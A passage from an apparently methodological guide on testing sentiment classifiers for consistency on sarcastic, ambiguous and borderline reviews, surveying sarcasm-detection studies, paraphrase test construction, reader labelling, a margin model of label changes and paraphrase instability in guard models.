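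Those are different tasks, so the gap between them could have other causes. Metin and Keküllüoğlu made a closer comparison by giving classifiers the same task on sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts. The classifiers had to detect hate speech against groups such as refugees, not sentiment, but the problem is the same because a sarcastic hateful post can look like praise.

GPT-4.1 labelled 87.8% of the 278 non-sarcastic posts correctly, but only 62.2% of the 201 sarcastic ones. For Llama 3.3, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 56.7%. Both models found most of the hateful sarcasm, but they also labelled many harmless sarcastic posts as hateful, often when the writer was criticising politicians. Four smaller classifiers trained for the task instead missed most of the hateful sarcasm. They found 66% to 82% of the hateful posts without sarcasm but only 29% to 40% of those with it, and often missed hostility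 expressed as mock praise. The sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts were different texts, so some of the gap may come from their content, but a drop of about 25 percentage points in GPT-4.1's accuracy is hard to dismiss.

Other recent tests ask only whether a text is sarcastic or satirical:

- *CFMS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right for 72% to 79% of examples in Chinese and English that included images.
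- In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), the best general-purpose model scored 63.1% on a collection of multimedia examples. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, scored 70.1% after training for the task.
- Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, tested satire in Romanian news sentences with words from other languages mixed in. Without extra training, GPT-5 mini scored 69.5% and Gemma 4 scored 68.1%. Mixed languages and missing context probably account for some of the difficulty.

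A sarcasm detection score does not measure how accurately a classifier labels the sentiment of sarcastic text. A classifier can label "Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch" negative because of the reference to charging, without detecting the sarcasm. It can also detect the sarcasm but reverse the sentiment of the wrong part of the sentence.

Sarcasm therefore remained a problem after language models replaced word lists. However, none of these tests measured how accurately a leading model from late 2026 labels the sentiment of sarcastic reviews. Such a model may do far better than GPT-4.1, but the shop would have to test it to find out.

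### Confidence

Shroff measured the confidence of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on 3,468 tweets from iSarcasm, a collection in which writers labelled their own tweets as sarcastic or not. The classifier's mean confidence was 0.741 on the 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the 2,601 others.

With so many tweets, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The published test statistic implies that if we picked one tweet from each group at random, the sarcastic one would have the lower confidence about 55% of the time. Confidence would therefore be almost useless for finding sarcastic reviews. Shroff takes the result as a sign that the classifier's confidence reflects uncertainty about irony, but the two groups may also have differed in topic, length or style.

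iSarcasm has no sentiment labels, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier made more errors on sarcastic tweets. Shroff reworded only the Yelp reviews, so the result also doesn't show whether the predicted labels of sarcastic tweets would change more often under rewording. Lower confidence often means a smaller margin, but a difference of 0.029 would not by itself make label changes much more likely.

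### Label changes under rewording

None of these studies gave a classifier several sarcastic versions of the same text and counted how often the label changed. Bhargava and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite sarcastic tweets, but only to remove the sarcasm, and they measured accuracy. Sarcasm could plausibly make labels less consistent because its cues conflict, but these studies provide no direct evidence that it does.

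Some evidence suggests the opposite for certain classifiers. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained each of their four smaller classifiers five times, with different random seeds. Of the hateful sarcastic posts that a classifier missed, it missed between 69% and 80% in all five runs. All 20 trained versions missed the same 23 of the 94 hateful sarcastic posts. Retraining a classifier isn't the same as rewording a text, but these repeated errors were clearly not close calls.

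A classifier that used only the words "great" and "good" would label all four Monday remarks positive, so its label would never change but would always be wrong. The classifier that also used "oh", "another Monday" and the exclamation mark got two of the four right, but it changed its label for two of the three rewordings of "Oh great, another Monday!" On sarcastic reviews, the more accurate of two classifiers may therefore be less consistent.

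## Building sarcastic test cases

The instruction "paraphrase this sarcastic text" doesn't tell a generator what to preserve, because a sarcastic text has both a literal meaning and an intended one. For the review "Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch", it could produce any of these:

- "Lovely, a phone that wants its charger by noon" is still sarcastic.
- "It's annoying that this phone needs charging before lunch" states the complaint directly.
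- "This phone needs charging before lunch" reports the fact but leaves out the feeling.
- "This is a great phone, and you charge it in the morning" keeps the praise and loses the complaint.

Only the sarcastic version and the direct complaint clearly express the customer's annoyance. They test different things, so the tester should ask for each separately.

### Three rewrites and their labels

Three kinds of rewrite keep the writer's opinion, so the label should stay the same in each.

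| Rewrite | Original text | Rewritten text | Expected label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic paraphrase | Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch. | Lovely, a phone that wants its charger by noon. | Negative |
| Literal rewrite | Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch. | It's annoying that this phone needs charging before lunch. | Negative |
| Sarcastic version of a sincere text | The battery is flat by lunchtime, and I'm fed up with it. | The battery is flat by lunchtime. Just what I wanted. | Negative |

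If the classifier gives different labels to two sarcastic wordings of the same complaint, it got one right and the other wrong. Ordinary paraphrase tests measure the same kind of instability, so sarcastic paraphrases belong in the shop's paraphrase sets.

A literal rewrite shows whether sarcasm is the problem. If the classifier labels the sarcastic review positive and the literal rewrite negative, it can handle the complaint but probably interpreted the sarcasm literally. The shop's specification forbids literal rewrites in ordinary paraphrase sets, so the tester should report their results separately.

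Another way to test the same weakness is to make a sincere review sarcastic. The classifier usually labels the sincere version correctly, and the tester checks whether it mislabels the sarcastic one. Sincere reviews are plentiful and easy to label, but the added sarcasm is artificial.

Both tests are worth using because rewriting can make a text easier to classify, whatever its tone. That would exaggerate the effect of sarcasm when the rewritten text is the literal one, and hide some of it when the rewritten text is the sarcastic one. An effect that appears in both tests is therefore more convincing.

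Adding sarcasm can also reverse an opinion. For a 2017 contest, Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (*Breaking NLP*) put scare quotes around "terrific" in the sentence "Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks." This turns the praise into criticism without changing the words, so it is a must-change edit. In both pairs of this kind, all six sentiment systems in the contest got one sentence right and the other wrong.

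### Tweets that their writers explained

Only the writer can confirm that a text was meant sarcastically, so Oprea and Magdy (2019) built *iSarcasm* by asking Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. Each user explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to give the same message without sarcasm.

The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so nobody could write one for the survey. Oprea and Magdy also discarded responses that took less than three minutes, and a linguist removed sarcastic tweets whose explanations were unclear. They kept 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones from 1,236 responses.

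One tweet calls staring into the fridge without choosing anything "a cool way to diet". The writer explained that it was a joke about indecision, not a real diet, and rewrote it to describe looking into the fridge "and then walking away with nothing cause I can never decide".

*SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) provides a later collection of 867 sarcastic English tweets and their writers' rewrites, plus 200 pairs for testing. Participants wrote the sarcastic texts in the test pairs on the spot because the survey platform restricted the collection of their tweets. Sarcasm written on request may differ from what people post spontaneously.

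The writers' rewrites still need checking. Abu Farha and colleagues collected about 2,000 Arabic texts, but many were not truly sarcastic or had uninformative rewrites, so native speakers had to check and improve them. One Arabic joke praises the footballer Mo Salah for saving a fish from drowning. Its literal rewrite says only that he "holds a fish", which expresses no opinion. In a milder English example from *X-PuDu at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), "Trying to know all this history tonight is gonna kill me" becomes a remark that it "is going to be a challenge", which some readers would call neutral.

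### Rewrites by readers

For *Sarcasm SIGN*, Peled and Reichart (2017) collected 3,000 tweets tagged #sarcasm, excluding any with links or images, and hired ten writers with backgrounds in comedy or literary paraphrasing to interpret them. Five writers rewrote each tweet to say what they thought it meant. If they saw no sarcasm, they were to leave the tweet unchanged.

The rewrites of "What a great way to end my night" include "Such a bad ending to my night" and "Oh what a great way to ruin my night". The second still sounds sarcastic, so a tester who needs a literal rewrite would have to reject it.

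Readers also disagree about how strong the intended feeling is. Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, had five crowd workers rewrite each of 1,000 ironic tweets. Other workers rejected about 5% of the rewrites, for example because the interpretation was wrong. In a sample of 500 pairs, 42% of the rewrites replaced a word with its opposite and 28% negated it. One tweet described pictures of somebody holding dead animals as "so flattering", which one worker rewrote as "so gross" and another as "not flattering". The second rewrite is milder, so the choice between them could decide whether a classifier with three labels should answer negative or neutral.

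The writer of a tweet may also know things that readers don't. In one iSarcasm tweet, the writer thanks somebody for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The writer explained that the person signing the books had accused them of lying about their travel plans, and in the rewrite they complain of being embarrassed in front of a large audience. A reader who knew none of this could easily take the tweet as sincere thanks.

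Readers often misjudge whether a writer is being sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy had three people judge each tweet in a test set and used the majority answer. The majority missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets that the majority considered sarcastic, 50 were not meant that way.

The shop's labels depend on both what the writer meant and what readers can tell from the text. The tester can therefore use the writers' labels to find texts that are certainly sarcastic, then keep only those that readers also understand as the writer meant them.

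### Adding sentiment labels

iSarcasm has no sentiment labels, so a tester has to add them. It isn't safe to label every sarcastic tweet negative. In one tweet, "the worst part about quitting cigarettes" is meeting old classmates at a vape shop. In the writer's own rewrite, this is one of the easier parts, which is much less negative than the tweet's literal wording.

Shroff compared two measures of a model's uncertainty on 300 of these tweets, using the majority vote of the model's own predictions in place of correct labels, which Shroff acknowledges as a limitation. Such labels would defeat the purpose of a sarcasm test, because a classifier that took a sarcastic tweet literally every time would be marked correct.

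A better method is to have different people label the tweet and its rewrite, and to keep the pair only if the labels match. Similarly, Peled and Reichart's judges decided whether machine-written interpretations had the same sentiment as the original tweets, so a sarcastic "Best day ever" matched "Worst day ever". On average, the judges agreed with each other 93.2% of the time.

### Making sincere reviews ironic

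Yi and Huang (2024), in *IAE*, automated the third kind of rewrite for negative Chinese reviews from Amazon and the takeaway platform Meituan. Their program finds the word that expresses the criticism and replaces it with praise that suits the same noun. In one example, a "really terrible goalkeeper" who let in six goals becomes a "really talented goalkeeper". The program can then add a sentence of general praise, such as "It is really praiseworthy", chosen to make a separate classifier they trained give the wrong label.

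They tested three classifiers on 500 negative reviews from each site. On the Meituan reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.4% to between 37.0% and 54.2%, depending on which classifier had guided the program. On the Amazon reviews, it fell from 94.4% to between 53.8% and 67.0%.

Four students then judged a mixture of original reviews and ironic ones that had fooled a classifier. They identified the correct sentiment for 86% of the ironic Meituan reviews and 91% of the originals. For Amazon, the figures were 84% and 90%. Most of the ironic reviews were therefore still recognisably negative, and the classifiers had misclassified them. But the students found the ironic reviews less fluent, rating them 3.50 and 3.75 out of 5 for the two sites, compared with 4.25 and 4.50 for the originals.

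The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how often BERT would misclassify ordinary sarcasm, because the program selected wording that would cause errors. The extra sentence also adds positive words, so a classifier could fail by counting them. The shop's tester should avoid adding praise that customers are unlikely to use.

Some reviews can't be made ironic by changing one word. Yi and Huang's example is a review that calls the food "really unpalatable" and recommends another restaurant. Replacing "unpalatable" with "delicious" doesn't produce irony, because nothing in the review then shows that the food was bad. Of 100 failed rewrites they examined, 38 had a similarly weak connection between the praise and its context. Sincere reviews that state a concrete fault, such as a battery that is flat by lunchtime, are therefore the best starting point.

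If a sarcastic test sentence mentions a fault, a classifier may be able to label it correctly from the words describing the fault. Mahler and colleagues wrote 12 pairs in which the edited sentence kept its sentiment but was meant to be harder to classify. None of the 12 pairs caused more than half of the systems to fail, and the researchers suspect that leftover negative words made the edited sentences easy to classify. Similarly, a classifier might label "The battery is flat by lunchtime. Just what I wanted" negative because of the word "flat", without responding to the sarcasm.

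### Making sarcastic passages neutral

In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) measured how removing sarcasm from passages affects question answering. They used a version of Llama 3.1, trained to change the tone of a text, to neutralize encyclopedia passages that a language model had made sarcastic. Four older models from the Llama 2 and Qwen2 families then answered questions using the passages.

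When the sarcastic passages were factually correct, rewriting them in a neutral tone raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with gains from 0.2 to 5.9. In two other tests, where some of the sarcastic passages also contained false facts, average accuracy changed by less than half a point, which makes sense because changing the tone does not correct the facts.

Removing the sarcasm may not explain the whole gain. Llama 2 70B improved the most, from 46.4% to 52.3%, but it had scored only 47.6% on the original encyclopedia passages, which were never sarcastic. The rewriting probably also helped in some other way, perhaps by simplifying the text. A literal rewrite of a sarcastic review could have the same side effect.

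### Checking one review and its rewrites

To check the phone example, the tester gives each version to five readers. Each reader sees only one version and answers three questions:

1. Is the writer being sarcastic?
2. Does the writer feel positive, negative or neutral about the phone?
3. How sure are you, from 1 to 5?

A reasonable rule is to accept a version if at least four of the five readers give the expected answers to the questions about sarcasm and feeling. These results are invented to show how the rule works:

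| Version | Text | Sarcastic | Negative | Average certainty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic original | Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch. | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4.4 | Keep |
| Sarcastic paraphrase | Lovely, a phone that wants its charger by noon. | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4.2 | Accept |
| Sarcastic paraphrase | A phone that needs charging before lunch is great. | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.0 | Reject: it could be sincere |
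| Literal rewrite | It's annoying that this phone needs charging before lunch. | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4.8 | Accept |
| Literal rewrite | This phone needs charging before lunch. | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | Reject: the feeling is missing |
| Sincere original | The battery is flat by lunchtime, and I'm fed up with it. | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.0 | Keep |
| Sarcastic version | The battery is flat by lunchtime. Just what I wanted. | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4.4 | Accept |
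| Sarcastic version | The battery is just what I wanted. | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4.6 | Reject: it reads as praise |

The readers will not catch every fault. "This phone is a disgrace" would pass as a literal rewrite, but it drops the reason for the complaint and makes the feeling stronger. Someone still has to compare each accepted version with its original, as with any other paraphrase.

If readers give an original review low certainty scores, it belongs with the ambiguous reviews. If they are much more certain about a sarcastic paraphrase than about its original, the generator has probably exaggerated the sarcasm and made the review easier to classify.

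The tester should not ask readers to classify sarcasm by type, because agreement can be low. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) divided sarcastic lines from a set of dialogues into seven types. Human agreement was 95% for non-sarcastic lines, but only 55% for "deadpan" sarcasm and 39% for "brooding" sarcasm.

Gao and colleagues also found that language models often mistook playful remarks for sarcasm. All the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misread one teasing accusation of lying as sarcasm. Those two models are now old, but a tester who wants to replace the readers with a newer model should first try it on friendly teasing.

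### Missing context and giveaway hashtags

Some sarcasm only makes sense in context, such as with a picture or an earlier message. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) uses sarcastic and sincere Reddit comments from a test set of 64,666 examples, many of which depend on an image or a linked article. To find examples that people could understand on their own, it keeps only those with a reply and at least 100 characters, which leaves 679, or about 1%.

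For the shop, the readers' answers are a better test of whether a review can stand alone than a minimum length would be. A minimum length would exclude the phone review, which has fewer than 50 characters.

Another option is to add the missing context. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) introduces the tweet "The only thing I got from college is a caffeine addiction" with a sentence about the number of assignments due that week. But the new sentence suggests stress even without the joke, so it could influence the label. A tester who adds context should include the same sentence in every version of the item.

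Tags such as #sarcasm, or "/s" on Reddit, reveal that a text is sarcastic, so the tester should remove them before anyone labels it. Without the tags, readers may miss the sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy examined an older collection of tweets that annotators had judged after such tags were removed. The annotators considered 486 of the 831 originally tagged tweets (58%) not sarcastic.

Removing every hashtag would go too far, because some carry part of a tweet's meaning. Ghosh and colleagues quote a tweet about studying five subjects whose complaint is in the final hashtag, "#worstsaturdaynight".

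Emoticons need similar care. In Ghosh and colleagues' example, "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)", a reader who doesn't know what driving in Detroit is like can recognize the irony only from the wink. A paraphrase that drops the wink may need to make the irony clearer in another way.

### Matched plain controls

Sarcastic reviews may also differ from plain ones in sentiment, length or topic, so the tester should pair each sarcastic review with a plain one that has the same label, a similar length and the same topic.

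| Review | Role | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch. | Sarcastic review | Negative |
| Disappointing battery that never lasts past my lunch break. | Matched plain control | Negative |
| Great, a phone that lasts until bedtime. | Sincere lookalike | Positive |

If the classifier changes its label for 12% of the sarcastic paraphrases and 10% of the paraphrases of the matched controls, most of the instability has little to do with sarcasm. This would be true even if the label changed for only 4% of the paraphrases of plain reviews in general.

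A sincere review with similar wording tests whether the classifier is relying on a stock phrase. A classifier that labelled every review beginning "Great, a phone that" negative would do well on the sarcastic reviews, but it would also label sincere praise as negative.

Literal rewrites need a control too, because they may be easier to classify for reasons unrelated to sarcasm. For example, they may be shorter. The writers' rewrites in iSarcasm average 14 words, while the tweets in the collection average about 20. The tester can have the same generator reword the matched plain reviews and shorten them by a similar amount. If accuracy rises by 25 percentage points when the generator makes the sarcastic reviews literal, and by 5 points when it rewords the plain ones, roughly 5 of the 25 points may come from the rewriting itself.

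## Ambiguous and borderline inputs

A review is ambiguous if competent readers disagree about its label, and borderline if a particular classifier scores it close to a decision boundary. If the shop replaced its classifier, different reviews would become borderline, but the same ones would still be ambiguous.

A review can be ambiguous, borderline, both or neither. In these invented results, five readers and a two-label classifier have judged four reviews:

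| Review | Readers' labels | Positive score | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts two days, which is more than I expected. | 5 positive | 0.81 | Neither |
| I expected less, but the battery lasts two days. | 5 positive | 0.46 | Borderline |
| Well, it's certainly a phone. | 3 negative, 2 positive | 0.94 | Ambiguous |
| It's fine for the price, I suppose. | 3 positive, 2 negative | 0.53 | Both |

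Every reader understands the "I expected less" review, so its low margin is a weakness of the classifier. Readers disagree about whether "Well, it's certainly a phone" is praise, but the classifier scores it as almost certainly positive. The distance of a score from 0.5 therefore doesn't show how clear a review is to readers.

### What readers dispute

Readers disagree about mixed reviews, such as "Great camera, terrible battery", when they weigh the two opinions differently. The order can also matter. "The battery is terrible but the camera is great" sounds more favourable than "The camera is great but the battery is terrible", because "but" emphasises what follows. The shop's specification lets the generator reorder clauses, which is harmless in most reviews but could change whether a mixed review reads as positive or negative.

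Faint praise such as "It's fine for the price" is hard to label because the customer may be mildly satisfied or politely disappointed. A paraphrase that changes "fine" to "good" breaks the rule against resolving ambiguities.

A factual complaint, such as "The phone restarts twice a day", describes a fault without expressing a feeling. It is neutral if the label covers only attitudes the customer states, and negative if the label also covers attitudes a reader would infer. Other reviews lack context. "Same as my last one" is praise if the last phone was good, but a reader can't tell from the review whether it was.

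Clearer instructions can settle some of these disputes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people and 13 language models label texts from 14 political science studies. For one study, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

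The shop could also add a rule that a reported fault counts as a complaint. The review "Same as my last one" will remain ambiguous because no rule can supply the missing context.

### Do disputed texts get borderline scores?

Language models tend to disagree more on texts that people also disagree on. In the seven studies with the higher human agreement, two models picked at random from the 13 would disagree on about 8% of the texts that the three people labelled unanimously, and on 27% of the texts that the people disagreed on. But each model could still assign high confidence to its own label.

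Nakamura and colleagues also ran seven of the models ten times on identical texts, at a temperature of 1, where a model's answers can vary. A label that changes between runs suggests a small margin. For GPT-OSS-20B, the label changed at least once for 41% of the texts that people disagreed about and 11% of the others. Llama 3.1 8B and one Qwen model also changed their labels significantly more often on disputed texts. The other four models showed no clear difference, and one of them, the larger Gemma model, changed its label on only 2% of disputed texts.

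Training on a single "correct" label may be one reason for this confidence. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's predicted probabilities with the shares of human labels on entailment examples that had 100 labels each. They measured the distance between the two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Training the model to favour the majority label raised its accuracy from 60% to 70% but increased the distance from 0.375 to 0.477. Training on the full label shares instead raised accuracy to 77% and reduced the distance to 0.181. A classifier can therefore get better at predicting the majority label while its scores become a worse guide to how much people disagree.

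### Why borderline texts change label more

A small change in score can move a text with a small margin across the boundary. A simple margin model illustrates the size of this effect. It uses the difference between the positive and negative raw scores instead of the final scores. On this scale the boundary is at 0, and the phone review's score of 0.81 becomes 1.45.

Suppose a seed has a margin of $m$ on the positive side. Rewording it adds a random shift $\varepsilon$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The label changes if $m + \varepsilon < 0$, which means that $\varepsilon < -m$. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives

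$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The same formula holds for a seed on the negative side. With $n$ independent paraphrases, the chance that at least one changes the label is

$$P(\text{any change}) = 1 - \left(1 - \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\right)^n$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the results are:

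| Margin, $m$ | Positive score | One paraphrase | Any of five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 34% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 16% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 2.3% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.13% | 0.7% |

The formula depends on several assumptions that real paraphrases can break:

- **The shifts average zero.** A generator that softens strong opinions pushes scores towards the boundary. With an average push of 0.3, the chance of a change at a margin of 1.5 rises from 0.13% to 0.8%.
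- **Large shifts are very rare.** In the phone example, the "I expected less" version lowered the raw score difference by 1.6. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a fall that large should happen less than once in 1,000 paraphrases, but a single influential word could cause one much more often.
- **All texts have the same $\sigma$.** If the conflicting cues in a sarcastic review doubled $\sigma$ to 1, the chance of a change at a margin of 1.5 would be 6.7%.
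- **The paraphrases are independent.** If a generator shifted the score by the same amount in all five, the chance of any change at a margin of 0.2 would be 34% instead of 88%.

With three labels, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested whether this gap predicts label changes. They gave six language models French texts with typos added, or with accents or apostrophes removed. The seven tasks included predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. For each model, they sorted the answers that were correct before the edits into quarters by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong, and that share rose with more edits. Spelling changes are not paraphrases, so this result supports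 the general pattern but not the percentages in the table.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested paraphrases on medical models that take both images and text. It measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers. If we picked at random one case in which a paraphrase changed the answer and one in which none did, the model would be less certain about the first case 82% of the time. Excluding paraphrases that altered the clinical meaning made almost no difference to this result.

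### Guard models and the limits of the margin model

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Each model gives an answer a safety score between 0 and 1, with the boundary between safe and unsafe at 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos measured label changes separately for high, middle and low scores. The percentages below are any-change rates, the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase got a different label from the original.

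| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Mid-range | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Pinneri and Louizos call the mid-range answers "ambiguous", but the groups depend only on the models' scores, so these answers are borderline in the sense used here.

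The margin model explains why mid-range labels changed far more often than confidently safe ones, but not how the confidently unsafe group behaved. A score of 0.1 is as far from the boundary as a score of 0.9, so under the margin model both labels should be equally stable. But in two of the six models, confidently unsafe labels changed even more often than mid-range ones.

This may be partly because each group covers a wide range of scores. If most of the safe answers scored about 0.99 and most of the unsafe ones about 0.15, the safe answers would have much larger margins. With $\sigma = 1$ and five paraphrases, the formula gives an any-change rate of almost zero for a score of 0.99 and about 19% for 0.15, which is still well below the observed 36% to 75%.

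An answer's original wording may also have given it an unusually low score. The formula assumes that paraphrases score around the same level as the seed, but the seed is only one of many possible wordings. If an answer would score about 0.7 in most wordings but happened to score 0.2 in the original, most of its paraphrases would score as safe. If nearly all of the answers were safe, many of the few with unsafe scores could have scored that way only because of their wording.

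Some paraphrases may also have been safer than the originals. One small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and judged whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. When tested on a separate set of sentence pairs, it accepted about 10% of the pairs that people had rated below 4 out of 5 for similarity. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The instruction changed, because the second version allows authorised people in. Because language models tend to soften offensive text, such errors would change more unsafe labels than safe ones.

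Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of answers in each group. The unsafe groups may have been small. For example, 5 changes among 14 answers would give the 35.71% reported for the smaller Granite model, and that result would be compatible with a true rate from 16% to 61%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between safe and unsafe answers in all six models, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

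The appendix also shows that the groups depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing ShieldGemma 9B's raw scores by 5 kept every answer's label the same but reduced the mid-range change rate from 50% to 3%, because it moved many stable answers into the middle group. In the margin model, this division shrinks $m$ and $\sigma$ equally, so the chance of a label change stays the same. A tester should therefore select the seeds with the smallest margins, such as the lowest quarter, instead of a fixed range of scores. Reporting results separately for each predicted label would reveal an imbalance like the one in the guard models.

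### Collecting several labels

The tester needs labels from several readers to find the ambiguous reviews, and even five readers can miss a dispute. If 20% of readers would reject the usual label, five readers chosen at random will all agree about a third of the time. If opinion is split 60 to 40, the majority of five readers will favour the less popular label 32% of the time. The shop could ask five readers about each seed, and ten more if any of the five disagrees. The tester should keep every reader's label, because a majority vote gives the same result whether readers split 14 to 1 or 8 to 7.

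LeWiDi-2025, the contest that Leonardelli and colleagues organised, was about predicting this kind of disagreement. Two of its datasets cover sarcasm and irony:

| | Sarcasm | Irony |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 7,036 replies to imagined situations, in English | 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages |
| Question for readers | How sarcastic is the reply, from 1 to 6? | Is the reply ironic? |
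| Readers per text | 4 to 6 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average |

The people who wrote the sarcasm replies also rated them, so the data include both intended and perceived sarcasm.

Systems had to predict the share of readers who gave each label. For irony, the score was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted shares $p_k$ and the actual shares $t_k$:

$$D = \sum_k |p_k - t_k|$$

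If 60% of readers call a reply ironic and a system predicts 80%, the distance is 0.4, which is 0.2 for "ironic" plus 0.2 for "not ironic". For sarcasm, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each share of the predicted distribution that has to move by how far along the rating scale it moves. In one example, Steve says "hi", the reply is "hi", and four readers rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3. If a system predicted that everyone would give a 1, a quarter of its prediction would have to move one point and another quarter two points, so the distance would be 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

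In a second task, systems had to predict each reader's own label. The overall winner of both tasks was Sorensen and Choi (2025), with *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. Lower numbers are better in every row:

| Measure | Winning system | Most common answer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, distance from readers' label shares | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Irony, wrong predictions of individual labels | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
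| Sarcasm, distance from readers' rating shares | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Sarcasm, average error for individual ratings, as a share of the scale | 15.6% | 23.9% | 35.2% |

In predicting label shares, the winner was statistically tied with one team for irony and another for sarcasm. Its prediction of the share of readers who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple baseline. That is too inaccurate to replace the shop's readers. The systems had also been given earlier labels from every reader in the test, so the contest did not measure how well they would predict the views of new readers.

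Sorensen and Choi trained a language model to predict how each reader would label a text, using examples of that reader's earlier labels, and then combined the predictions to estimate the share of readers choosing each label. When they gave the model only one example per reader, the sarcasm distance rose from 0.746 to 0.851. Removing the readers' age and gender hardly changed the distance. Earlier labels were therefore much more useful than demographic information for predicting a reader's sarcasm ratings.

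In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, the second-placed team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that its models often predicted agreement where readers had split. In one example, someone recalls old Indian coins and a time when a silver rupee was a day's pay, and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the readers considered the reply ironic, though it looks like a simple question.

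### Is a changed label on a disputed text an error?

When a classifier gives a text and its paraphrase different labels, at least one label is normally wrong, because both texts have the same correct label. This reasoning fails when readers cannot agree on the correct label. If eight readers consider a review positive and seven consider it negative, both labels are defensible, so switching between them does not prove an error.

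There is some evidence that when classifiers change their label for an input, they tend to switch to a plausible alternative. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), language models labelled entailment examples that humans had also labelled, and sometimes changed their label when the example was presented differently. In two datasets, 87% and 92% of these changes went to whichever of the two remaining labels more humans had chosen, compared with about 50% for a random choice. The figures were similar when the model's original label had been correct. But even the more popular of the two remaining labels may have had very little human support, so many of the changes could have been mistakes.

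Asking experts would not always settle which label is correct either. Nakamura and colleagues asked subject specialists to label texts from two of the political science studies. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the language models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed most.

A classifier can be unfair even if each of its labels is defensible. Suppose the shop offers a refund to every customer whose review the classifier labels negative. Two customers could have the same mixed opinion, but only one might get a refund because one wrote "but" and the other wrote "although". The shop can reasonably accept either label for an ambiguous review, but an irrelevant choice of words shouldn't determine which label the review gets.

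Whether a changed label matters therefore depends on how the shop uses the labels. If it uses them to make decisions about individual customers, the inconsistency is a fault even if the review has no correct label. It matters much less in a monthly count of positive reviews, provided that changes in the two directions roughly cancel out. In either case, the tester should identify the ambiguous reviews before running the classifier, because it is too easy to excuse a failure by calling the review unclear afterwards.

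### Scoring disputed texts

Instead of counting label changes, a tester can compare the scores. A classifier that gives a review a positive score of 0.52 and its paraphrase 0.48 has changed its label, but the Manhattan distance between the two sets of scores is only 0.08. If the positive scores are 0.90 and 0.55, the label stays the same but the distance is 0.70. The tester can also compare each version's scores with the shares of readers who chose each label, since the paraphrase may have slightly shifted readers' opinions too. Both comparisons require a classifier that provides scores. Running a prompted model repeatedly is a poor substitute if it gives the same label almost every time, as the Gemma models did.

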